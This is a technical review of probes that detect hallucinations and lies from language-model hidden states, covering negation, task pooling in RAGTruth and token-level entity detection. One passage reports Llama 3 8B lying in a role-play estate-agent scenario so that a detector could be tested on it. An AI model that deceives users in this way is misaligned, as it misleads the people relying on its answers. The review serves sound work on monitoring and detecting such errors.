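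A probe trained only on affirmative statements can misclassify negated ones. Suppose the two arrows are perpendicular, t_G has length 1, t_P has length 1.2, and μ has been subtracted from every hidden state. True affirmative statements then average t_G + t_P, and false ones average −(t_G + t_P). A simple probe trained on them will therefore use w = t_G + t_P and call a statement true if its score is above zero. Because the arrows are perpendicular, a true affirmative statement scores 1² + 1.2² = 2.44. For a true negated statement, the second term changes sign, so the score is 1² − 1.2² = −0.44 and the probe calls the statement false.

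| Statement | h − μ | Score with w = t_G + t_P | Score with w = t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | t_G + t_P | +2.44 | +1 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −t_G − t_P | −2.44 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | t_G − t_P | −0.44 | +1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −t_G + t_P | +0.44 | −1 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on equal numbers of both kinds fixes this. The t_P terms cancel, so the true statements average t_G and the false ones average −t_G. The probe then uses w = t_G and correctly classifies true and false statements of both kinds.

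The outcome depends on the length of t_P. If it were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the affirmative-only probe would score the true negated statement at 1 − 0.64 = +0.36. The sign is correct, but the margin is so much smaller than the +1.64 for a true affirmative statement that ordinary variation between sentences would cause many errors. A mixture of such cases would produce accuracies a little under 50%, like those on LLaMA 30b.

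What the simple probe learns also depends on the proportion of affirmative sentences in its training data. If that proportion is a, the probe learns w = t_G + (2a − 1)·t_P. With 75% affirmative sentences, the true negated statement scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.44 = +0.28, which is right, but with 90% it scores −0.15, which is wrong. In Levinstein and Herrmann's wider training on facts, only 550 of more than 16,600 sentences, about 3%, came from the negated set. Levinstein and Herrmann used small neural networks, so the arithmetic doesn't transfer exactly, but the shortage of negated examples may explain much of why the wider training helped so little.

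Negated sentences also have their own average, μ, and the right μ to subtract from a new sentence is unknown in live use. If the averages differ along w, the scores of all negated statements shift up or down together, and a threshold that suits affirmative sentences will label most negated ones the same way. To address this, Bürger and colleagues' detector, TTPD, reduces each hidden state to two numbers, its position along t_G and its position along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. A logistic regression then classifies the sentence from those two numbers, which in effect allows a different threshold for each kind of sentence.

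The hidden states of Llama 3 8B fit the model well. At layer 12, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements combined. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

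However, a probe can use more than these two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the hidden states of sentences about cities, a new probe could still separate the true sentences from the false ones, but it failed on other topics. Each topic therefore also has its own clues, and a probe trained on a single topic can rely on them.

### What 94% accuracy refers to

Bürger and colleagues report accuracies of about 94% on two very different tests, one of which covers new topics. For that test, they trained TTPD on affirmative and negated statements about five of six topics, such as the location of cities, the meaning of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements, and tested it on the sixth. TTPD averaged 93.9%, while an ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced mixture reached 94.6%. Training on both affirmative and negated statements is therefore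 mainly what fixes the problem with negation, and TTPD's special design added nothing on this test.

The other test uses lies that the model wrote itself. Llama 3 8B played roles in 26 scenarios, each with one version that gave it a reason to lie and one that didn't. In one scenario, an estate agent with a sales target has to answer a buyer's question about pests in a house that has hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues generated 208 replies, which the first author sorted by hand, keeping 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. TTPD, trained only on simple statements, classified 93.8% of these correctly. Logistic regression classified 79% correctly and CCS 73%, and the accuracy of both varied widely between training runs.

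Logistic regression and TTPD looked equally good on new topics but differed by about 15 points on a new kind of text. A builder who tests a detector only on new topics would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The stated margin of 1.5 points on the 93.8% figure covers only variation from the choice of training sample. With 104 replies, the usual 95% margin for sampling error is about 5 points either way. Half of the replies, including all the ambiguous ones, were excluded before scoring. More importantly, the prompt mentioned the termites, so the model's input contained the fact that its lie contradicted. When a model invents a date because it has never learned the right one, its hidden states may contain no such contradiction. The result shows that a truth signal from simple sentences can carry over to dialogue, but it isn't an estimate of how many accidental errors TTPD would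 catch.

### One truth signal or several

Live text differs from training sentences in other ways besides negation. A product may also need the same detector to work on trivia, summaries, arithmetic and common-sense questions. Liu and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues each studied transfer between such tasks and reached different conclusions.

Liu and colleagues looked for one hyperplane that would work for every task. Because a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had almost failed on other datasets, they collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the other eight, which covered short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion, and where chance accuracy was 50%.

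| Method, Llama 2 7B | No training data from the test task | Training data also from the test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Probe, difference of averages | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Retraining the whole model as a judge | 77.7% | 85.2% |

The figures of about 70% in the first column are the main evidence for a shared truth signal. The logistic regression gained ten points when its training data also included data from the test datasets, so a good part of what it used was specific to those datasets. The difference of averages gained only one point. It is a cruder probe, but it is less able to fit peculiarities of the training data.

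Adding tasks improved the results, but adding examples made almost no difference. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. A company with a fixed labelling budget would therefore do better to label a few examples of many kinds of question than many examples of one kind.

Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. For Mistral-7b-instruct, most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely outperformed the best method based on token probabilities, so these scores are weak support for a shared truth signal. On a set of maths problems, that method scored 0.71 without any training, while a probe trained on the maths problems themselves scored 0.92. Probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another, or among tests of common-sense reasoning. They conclude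 that models have several "skill-specific" truth signals.

Their scoring makes transfer look better than it would be in a product. If a probe ranked a new dataset backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, they counted it as 0.7, because they wanted to know whether any signal was present. A live detector with an AUROC of 0.3 would flag wrong answers less often than right ones, and nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples from the new task.

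The two sets of results are compatible. Orgad and colleagues did not train a probe on many datasets at once, but they suggest that doing so might improve transfer. Liu and colleagues did, and found a signal that is common to many tasks but weaker than the task-specific ones. Their test was also easier, because most of their wrong answers were supplied, while Orgad and colleagues used the tested models' own errors. On Mistral 7B, Liu and colleagues' best probe beat the better of two simpler methods by 13 points, but on Llama 2 13B it reached 73.9% against 72.7% for just asking the model. If a product handles one narrow task, its builder has little reason to depend on the shared signal when they could train a probe on the product's own data. A product that handles all kinds of tasks has to depend on the shared signal unless it can recognise the task first. If it does depend on that signal,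 its builder must make sure that the detector isn't merely learning which tasks produce more errors.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues tested whether the misspellings and unusual phrasing in people's writing remove the truth signal itself. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so a drop in AUROC meant that true and false statements had become harder to tell apart in the hidden states, and not just that a probe trained on the original text was using the wrong direction.

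Negation did not reduce the AUROC under these conditions. This agrees with the two-direction model, in which true and false statements are as easy to separate when negated as when affirmative, once the probe has been trained on some negated ones. The other changes all reduced the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. For typos, punctuation and word order, the loss grew with the statement's perplexity. P(True), the probability the model itself assigns to a statement being true, lost accuracy faster than the probes did, so switching to it would not have helped.

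Haller and colleagues found that translation reduced the AUROC more than the rise in perplexity would predict. But Bürger and colleagues found that TTPD lost only a few percentage points when moved from English to German, even though it had trained on English alone. The studies used different languages and datasets. A native speaker had also checked the German sentences, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on a machine translation model, so bad translations may explain some of the loss they found. Developers of a multilingual product should measure the detector's performance in each language separately.

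On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, the AUROC was higher for questions the model could answer correctly than for the whole set. Users would want the opposite, because a flag is most useful when the model doesn't know the answer. As the wording changed, the signal declined about as fast on questions the model got right as on the whole set. The signal held up well for sociology and marketing, but for world history it started strong and then fell sharply. It was not consistently more robust for subjects with more familiar text, so more training text about a subject may not be enough to stabilise its signal.

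These tests are harsher than normal use in some ways. Few people scatter punctuation through a sentence, and an assistant's answers contain few typos. The user's question may contain many, though, and it also affects the hidden states. Haller and colleagues left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to generate many that keep the exact meaning. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) used paraphrases but measured the models' answers instead of their hidden states. Rewording multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Paraphrasing can therefore change how many errors a model makes, but its effect on a probe's ability to detect them remains largely unmeasured.

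### When the wrong answer follows the instructions

A chat assistant's answers usually follow instructions, so following instructions may also correlate with truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant, and they used only questions where that normal answer is correct. One of the probes they tested is a logistic regression trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, similar to earlier work by Bürger, a co-author.

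In one test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on simple statements had an AUROC of 0.07 for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In 93 of 100 pairs, it gave the well-formatted wrong answer the higher truthfulness score.

Another test had the models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Some probes did well as long as the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. Because a probe could tell these answers apart by recognising the prompt, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's prompt. One probe's AUROC then fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

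They then trained their own probe on the same kind of simple statements and on yes-or-no questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. The false answer to these questions is both obedient and more probable, so the probe can't use obedience or probability as a sign of truth. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three probes trained on simple statements.

| Training data | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, shared prompt | Wrong answer is more probable | Wrong answer obeys the format |
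|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| Statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Chat replies plus ordered wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Putting the statements into chat form made a large difference for the characters, so training text should resemble the product's format as well as its subject matter. The perfect scores in the last row are weaker evidence than the results for the characters, because the training examples were designed to break exactly those links but included no role-play.

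In everyday use, most answers, right or wrong, will follow the formatting instructions, so the effect on a product would be much smaller than an AUROC of 0.07 suggests. It would appear when accuracy conflicts with those instructions, for example when an operator's prompt demands a one-word answer but the accurate answer needs a qualification. A detector with this fault would tend to pass the wrong one-word answer. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single replies, so they didn't measure how the signal changes over a conversation.

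### Larger models and more varied training data

Detectors work better on larger models when the text is of a familiar kind. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, especially for negated statements. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four kinds of detector on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models when the prompt led the models to lie.

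A larger model doesn't reliably make a detector robust. As wording became less familiar in the tests by Haller and colleagues, the truth signal was lost fastest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and slowest in the small Gemma 3 4B. The failures with shared prompts and formatting rules occurred on models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. When Cooney moved from prompted lies to models trained to hold hidden beliefs, probes and a detector based on token probabilities both became much less accurate. Hidden beliefs involve deception more than ordinary error, but the drop shows that a detector that does well on one kind of falsehood won't necessarily do well on another, even with a large model.

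Training on more varied data has worked better, provided that the variety breaks a false link between correctness and some other feature. The largest training set that von Klinski and colleagues tested had 129,776 replies, and the probe trained on it still scored 0.032 when the wrong answer followed the format. Their own probe needed only three topics and three sentence formats. A product team can apply this by listing the features that usually accompany correct answers in its data, such as length, format, confident wording or agreement with the user. It can then add wrong answers that have those features and right answers that lack them.

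A list of features that could mislead a probe is never complete. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested one of Cooney's probes, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, it scored almost perfectly on the tests for probability, a character's beliefs and formatting, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. Something other than the three suspected features misled it, and the researchers have not identified what.

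## Answers drawn from supplied documents: the RAGTruth tests

Many products built on language models search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's request, put those passages into the prompt, and instruct the model to answer from them. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model current and specific information beyond what it learned in training, but the model can still contradict the passages or add details that they don't contain. A detector for such a product has to predict whether the passages support the answer.

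### Three tasks with very different error rates

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, introduced a benchmark of the same name for this kind of error. Six models answered each of its 2,965 prompts: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts cover three tasks:

- Question answering: an everyday question with three retrieved passages.
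- Summarising: a news article to shorten.
- Data-to-text: a record of a restaurant or bar from the review site Yelp, to turn into a written overview. The record is in JSON, a format of labelled fields such as "WiFi: no", and comes with up to three customer reviews.

Two people read every answer and marked each stretch of text that the source contradicted or didn't support. Unsupported details counted even if they were true, and so did reading an empty field as "no". The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained any such text, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Tests of most detectors count the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one marked stretch.

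Across the six models, 69% of data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 29% for question answering and 30% for summaries. In one data-to-text answer, Llama 2 7B wrote that an Indian restaurant had free WiFi, although the supplied record listed WiFi as unavailable.

Such a high base rate can make a useless detector look good. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to check the answers, it caught all the bad data-to-text answers, with a precision of 64.3%. *Grounding Probes* reports that the same share of these test answers are bad, so GPT-4-turbo must have flagged nearly every answer, good or bad. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was still 78 out of 100 on this task, far above its 46 and 48 on the other two.

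### What ReDeEP measures

SAPLMA and most other probes are trained on labeled examples to recognize hidden states that accompany errors. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a theory of how RAG errors arise. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which appears to add knowledge stored during training. Sun and colleagues argue that hallucinations occur when the model loses information that its attention heads took from the documents and its feed-forward networks add too much stored knowledge.

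ReDeEP computes a score for each of these:

- The external context score, E, measures use of the documents. For each token of the answer, ReDeEP takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most, averages their hidden states, and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the answer token.
- The parametric knowledge score, P, measures use of stored knowledge. ReDeEP converts the hidden state before and after a feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token, and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

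The hallucination score of a token is then

H = α·ΣP − β·ΣE

where α and β are positive weights and the sums run over the layers and heads most closely linked to hallucinations. Averaging H over the answer gives the final score. A second version works on larger chunks of text instead of single tokens.

In Llama 2 7B's answers to the training prompts, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower average context scores when the answer contained a hallucination. This may be weaker support for the theory than it looks, because Sun and colleagues appear to have combined all three tasks in the comparison. Heads that behave differently when the source is JSON could produce a similar result. By Niu and colleagues' counts, the JSON task accounted for about half of Llama 2 7B's answers that contained hallucinations but only about an eighth of those that didn't.

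### A rule that never reads the answer

Dubanowska and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the evaluation of ReDeEP had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues had reported a single score across all of RAGTruth's tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries, so a detector could score well by recognising the task.

Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a naive rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others, then compared its AUROC with the published results.

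| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.712 | 0.809 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.818 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.824 |

The rule beat SAPLMA on both models and came within 0.04 of the better version of ReDeEP. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last layer to predict whether a prompt came from the JSON task, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. Any probe trained on all three tasks can therefore identify the task from the hidden states, and training will favor doing so because the task predicts the label.

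### How pooling raises AUROC

Suppose a detector gives every restaurant description a score of 0.8 and every summary a score of 0.2, whatever they contain.

| | Wrong | Correct | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 restaurant descriptions | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 summaries | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

Among the descriptions alone, every wrong answer ties with every correct one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the same is true of the summaries. Pooling the two tasks gives 10 wrong and 10 correct answers, which form 100 pairs:

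- 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of a wrong description and a correct summary, where the wrong answer scores higher
- 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of a wrong summary and a correct description, where it scores lower
- 16 + 16 = 32 pairs from the same task, which tie

The pooled AUROC is (64 + 32/2) / 100 = 0.80, although the detector can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones on the same task. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are wrong.

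The real figures work the same way. RAGTruth's test set has 150 Llama 2 7B answers per task, and the study's results imply that 123 of the data-to-text answers are bad, along with 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The naive rule catches 123 of the 226 bad answers, a recall of 54.4%, and flags 27 of the 224 good ones, a false positive rate of 12.1%. For a detector that only outputs yes or no,

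AUROC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712

which matches the published figure. Only 27% of all the pairs compare two answers from the same task. Nearly half pair a bad data-to-text answer with a good answer from another task, and the rule gets all of those right.

In a product, 82% of the rule's flags would be correct, but the rule would miss every bad summary and every bad answer to a question, so it would not help a company that used the model only for summaries.

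### Scores within each task

Dubanowska and colleagues then measured each detector on one task at a time. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B, including their own run of SAPLMA, which scored a little higher than the published one.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
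| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Every detector scored higher on the pooled data than on any single task. With 150 answers per task, a detector that guesses at random would score within about 0.10 to 0.12 of 0.5 in 95% of cases. ReDeEP's 0.40 on data-to-text is consistent with guessing, and so are all of SAPLMA's results except a borderline one on summaries. Logistic regression scored above that range on all three tasks, so the hidden states contain some information about errors within a task.

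The logistic regression may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Its AUROC equals its recall in most of the study's results, which happens when researchers average recall over both classes and compute AUROC from yes-or-no outputs instead of the underlying scores. Computing AUROC this way usually lowers it. However, Dubanowska and colleagues report results from the best layer they found, which slightly inflates the probe's results.

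The results also varied a lot between models. On Llama 3 8B, logistic regression scored 0.88 for question answering but 0.50 for data-to-text and 0.52 for summaries. Llama 3 8B was not one of RAGTruth's original six models. Sun and colleagues added its answers and labelled them themselves, according to *LUMINA* (2025).

### Moving to another task or dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, as new test data. SQuAD resembles RAGTruth's question-answering task, so a detector of unsupported answers should have a reasonable chance of working on it.

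Logistic regression trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD scored 0.51 to 0.54 with Llama 2 7B, depending on which tasks it was trained on, and 0.50 to 0.51 with Llama 3 8B. When trained on SQuAD, it scored 0.69 and 0.70, respectively. In the same transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, SAPLMA scored between 0.44 and 0.56, and ReDeEP scored 0.52 with Llama 2 7B and 0.59 with Llama 3 8B.

Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another did little better. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on tasks it had not trained on. A few results were higher, such as SAPLMA's 0.65 when trained on summaries and tested on data-to-text. Much of the weakness did not come from the change of task, because in the same set of runs logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had trained on, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 in the main results.

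ReDeEP has few trained weights, but its builder still has to choose heads, layers and the values of α and β. Settings chosen for RAGTruth did not carry over to Dolly, another set of human-labelled answers. On Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.50 on Dolly with those settings and 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also tested ReDeEP on a new benchmark, TRIVIA+. ReDeEP's F1 fell from 0.63 on RAGTruth to 0.54 on TRIVIA+ with Llama 2 7B, and from 0.61 to 0.53 with Llama 2 13B.

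### How far the conclusion reaches

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that current methods based on model internals are unlikely to generalise to unseen data. The evidence for this is narrower than the evidence about pooling.

The study included only probes trained on small models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini), so its results don't show how a probe would behave on a model the size of today's commercial systems.

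Their logistic regression used only the hidden state of the answer's last token, which is a poor choice for long answers. RAGTruth answers average 131 words, and a single wrong detail near the start can make an answer a hallucination. On RAGTruth, *Grounding Probes* found that averaging the hidden states over the whole answer beat using a single token's by at least 0.07 AUROC at every layer tested in all four models.

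The choice of layer may also have lowered the probes' scores. For the transfer tests, Dubanowska and colleagues kept the layer that had scored best on the pooled tasks. A layer can score best there by distinguishing JSON from prose, which is the effect they warn about. Fixing the layer in advance is realistic, since a product team can't choose one using data it hasn't seen, but the layer with the best average score within tasks would have been a fairer choice.

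The definition of an error also differs, because the SQuAD labels record whether an answer was correct, while a RAGTruth probe is trained to detect unsupported details. To produce the SQuAD labels, Dubanowska and colleagues had each model answer the questions and used Llama 3 70B to compare its answers with reference answers written by people.

Labels from a language model also contain mistakes. *TPA* (2025) compared Claude Opus 4.6's labels for 450 Llama 2 7B answers with RAGTruth's human labels and found 82% agreement. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than labeling RAGTruth answers, so the SQuAD labels may be more accurate. They were at least good enough for a probe trained on them to reach 0.69.

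### Better transfer in a later study

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a published reply, although it does not address the Samsung study. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features have a recognisable meaning. For example, Xiong and colleagues found one in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to numbers and dates the source doesn't support. Their detector, RAGLens, takes each feature's highest value in the answer, keeps the most informative features, and adds up their contributions.

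With Llama 2 7B, RAGLens scored 0.82 to 0.88 on the RAGTruth task it was trained on and 0.54 to 0.83 on the other two. It transferred best from summaries to question answering (0.83) and worst from data-to-text to summaries (0.54). Dubanowska and colleagues had also tried sparse autoencoder features with Llama 2 7B. They scored only 0.62 to 0.71 within tasks and about 0.5 in most of their transfer tests, so sparse features alone don't explain RAGLens's better results.

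Part of the difference may come from another kind of pooling, across models. Xiong and colleagues report 0.88 for all of RAGTruth in this experiment but 0.84 for Llama 2 7B's own answers, which suggests that the experiment covered answers from all six models. Their error rates differ widely. In question answering, 5% of GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of Llama 2 7B's. By Niu and colleagues' counts, a score based only on which model wrote the answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on that task. A detector could therefore appear to detect errors when it is only recognising a model's style, even when results are split by task. Still, 0.83 is well above 0.73, so some of the transfer is probably genuine.

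*Grounding Probes* likewise reports better transfer for probes that read a separate model's hidden states. Its best pooled AUROC of 0.894 fell only to 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks. How much pooling inflates scores depends on how good the detector is within each task. Detectors that don't use hidden states can also transfer poorly. *RAGognizer* (2026) found that LettuceDetect, which reads only the text, did well on the type of data it had trained on and worse on other datasets.

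Dubanowska and colleagues' claim that generalisation is out of reach was therefore too strong, though they wrote that new methods might overturn it. Their criticism of pooled scores holds up much better because it doesn't depend on assumptions about layers or tokens, and anyone can check it from the counts of good and bad answers.

### The study's advice for evaluating detectors

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend starting with a rigorous definition of hallucination, and then:

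1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training data.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels.
4. Check that it handles logical changes such as negation.
5. Try to locate the wrong part of the answer.

The naive rules should cover answer length as well as the task. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length can rival complex detectors. In *Grounding Probes*, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question answering. That is higher than the logistic regression scored on the same task with Llama 2 7B, although the 0.71 is pooled across all six models.

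Results for each task are also more useful to a product team than an overall score. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that removes doubtful claims from answers, and 63% of the answers it worked on were data-to-text. Removing these claims lowered the rate of judged hallucinations by about 48 percentage points for summaries and for question answering, but by only 34 for data-to-text. The overall average mostly reflects the data-to-text result, so it would understate the benefit for a product that only summarises.

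Testing whether a detector can locate the error within an answer would guard directly against the pooling problem. A detector that has only recognised a restaurant record could not pick out the words "free WiFi" as the error. RAGTruth's human labels mark the exact words that are wrong, so researchers could run this test, but in 2025 Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no detector based purely on hidden states that anyone had evaluated this way.

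## Long answers: flagging invented names, dates and citations

A flag on a whole answer is little help when the answer runs to several paragraphs. A model asked about a court case may get the court and the year right but invent the judge, and a reader who only knows that something is wrong has to check every detail. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it, so a product could mark only the judge's name. Sky CH-Wang and colleagues had built token-level probes in 2024, but those test whether text agrees with a supplied document, while the 2025 probes test whether it is factually true.

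Older checkers for long answers, such as SAFE and FActScore, split an answer into claims and look up each one. A single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, which is too slow and expensive while the model is writing. A claim is also incomplete until the sentence ends, and a reworded claim no longer lines up with the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore look for false entities (names, places, dates, quantities, citations and similar details). An entity occupies a specific run of tokens, and most false claims contain at least one entity that is invented or misused.

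Some errors don't fit this scheme. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though neither the academy nor the year is invented. The labels can then cover the whole phrase, but most labels are short, with a median length of five tokens.

### Labels from a model with web search

The training questions came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and LongFact++, a set ten times larger. Obeso and colleagues made LongFact++ because the LongFact prompts often drew vague answers. It includes questions on narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark American court cases. Every prompt ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, which produces plenty of errors for training a probe but also makes errors more common than they would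 be in most products.

Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked them up, and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would count as unsupported. Obeso and colleagues treated both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations. Claude occasionally reported an entity that wasn't in the answer, so they discarded any that didn't match the text word for word.

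Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in two main ways. First, a person who hadn't seen the labels looked up 50 random entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The sample is small, so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Second, a language model rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages to include 904 errors, such as wrong dates. Claude caught 729 of these, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations. The researchers warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model's answers usually contain.

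Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out as an entity, but it failed to pick out 175 others. The probes are scored only on entities that Claude picked out, so an error it overlooked doesn't count against a probe, and a probe's recall over all errors may be lower than the published figure.

The false positives could matter even more. Suppose Claude labels 35% of entities as hallucinated, including 15.8% of the correct ones, as in the planted test. Then only about 23% of entities are wrong, and about a third of the hallucination labels are mistaken. A probe trained and tested on such labels scores better if it predicts which true details Claude will fail to confirm. When Obeso and colleagues had the larger Claude Opus 4 label 224 of the test answers instead, AUROC changed by only about 0.01. This suggests that the choice of annotator matters little, although two models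 from one company may make the same mistakes.

### The wrong token in "born in 2002"

If a person was born in 2001 and the model writes "born in 2002", Claude may mark the whole phrase as false, although only the last token, "02", is wrong. Training a probe to give every token in the phrase a high score would teach it that "born" and "in" are signs of an error.

Obeso and colleagues deal with this by adding a second term to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

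loss = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all marked entities. pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, yᵢ is the token's label, and yₛ is the label of entity s. Labels are 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The second term, the span-maximum loss, uses only the highest score in each entity.

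Suppose a date is wrong and the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-by-token penalty is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, nearly all of it for low scores on harmless tokens. The span-maximum penalty is just 0.11, because it depends only on the highest score. If the date were correct, the span-maximum penalty would be 2.30, and the probe could reduce it only by lowering its score for "02". To keep this penalty small, the probe must therefore give a high score to at least one token in a hallucinated entity and low scores to every token in a supported one.

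The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token, which keeps training stable, and later concentrates on the most informative token in each entity. Orgad and colleagues needed another language model call to find the token that carries the answer, whereas a probe trained with the span-maximum loss learns which token to use.

In the first sum, the weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a marked entity and 1 for all others. Most tokens lie outside any entity, and without this weighting they would dominate training. The weighting also reduces the effect of errors that Claude failed to mark, because a high score on them carries a smaller penalty.

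In the tests on long answers, an entity's score is likewise the highest score among its tokens. This makes the tests somewhat easier than live use, where nobody has marked the entities beforehand. A live detector may also give a high score to an ordinary word between two entities, and the published false positive rate does not count these flags.

### A linear probe or LoRA adapters

The simpler detector is a standard linear probe that reads the hidden state 95% of the way through the model's layers and does not change what the model writes.

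The other version adds LoRA adapters to all the layers below the probe. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, which has about 67 million entries, two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 262,000 entries in total. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together, so errors become easier to detect in the hidden states.

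But the model also uses those hidden states to choose its next token, so the adapters can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the modified model's answers with the original's on a set of difficult requests, where a score of 50% means the two are equally good. They also tested the model's knowledge with the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

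| Detector on Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on LongFact | Win rate against original | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no restraint | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, default setting | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
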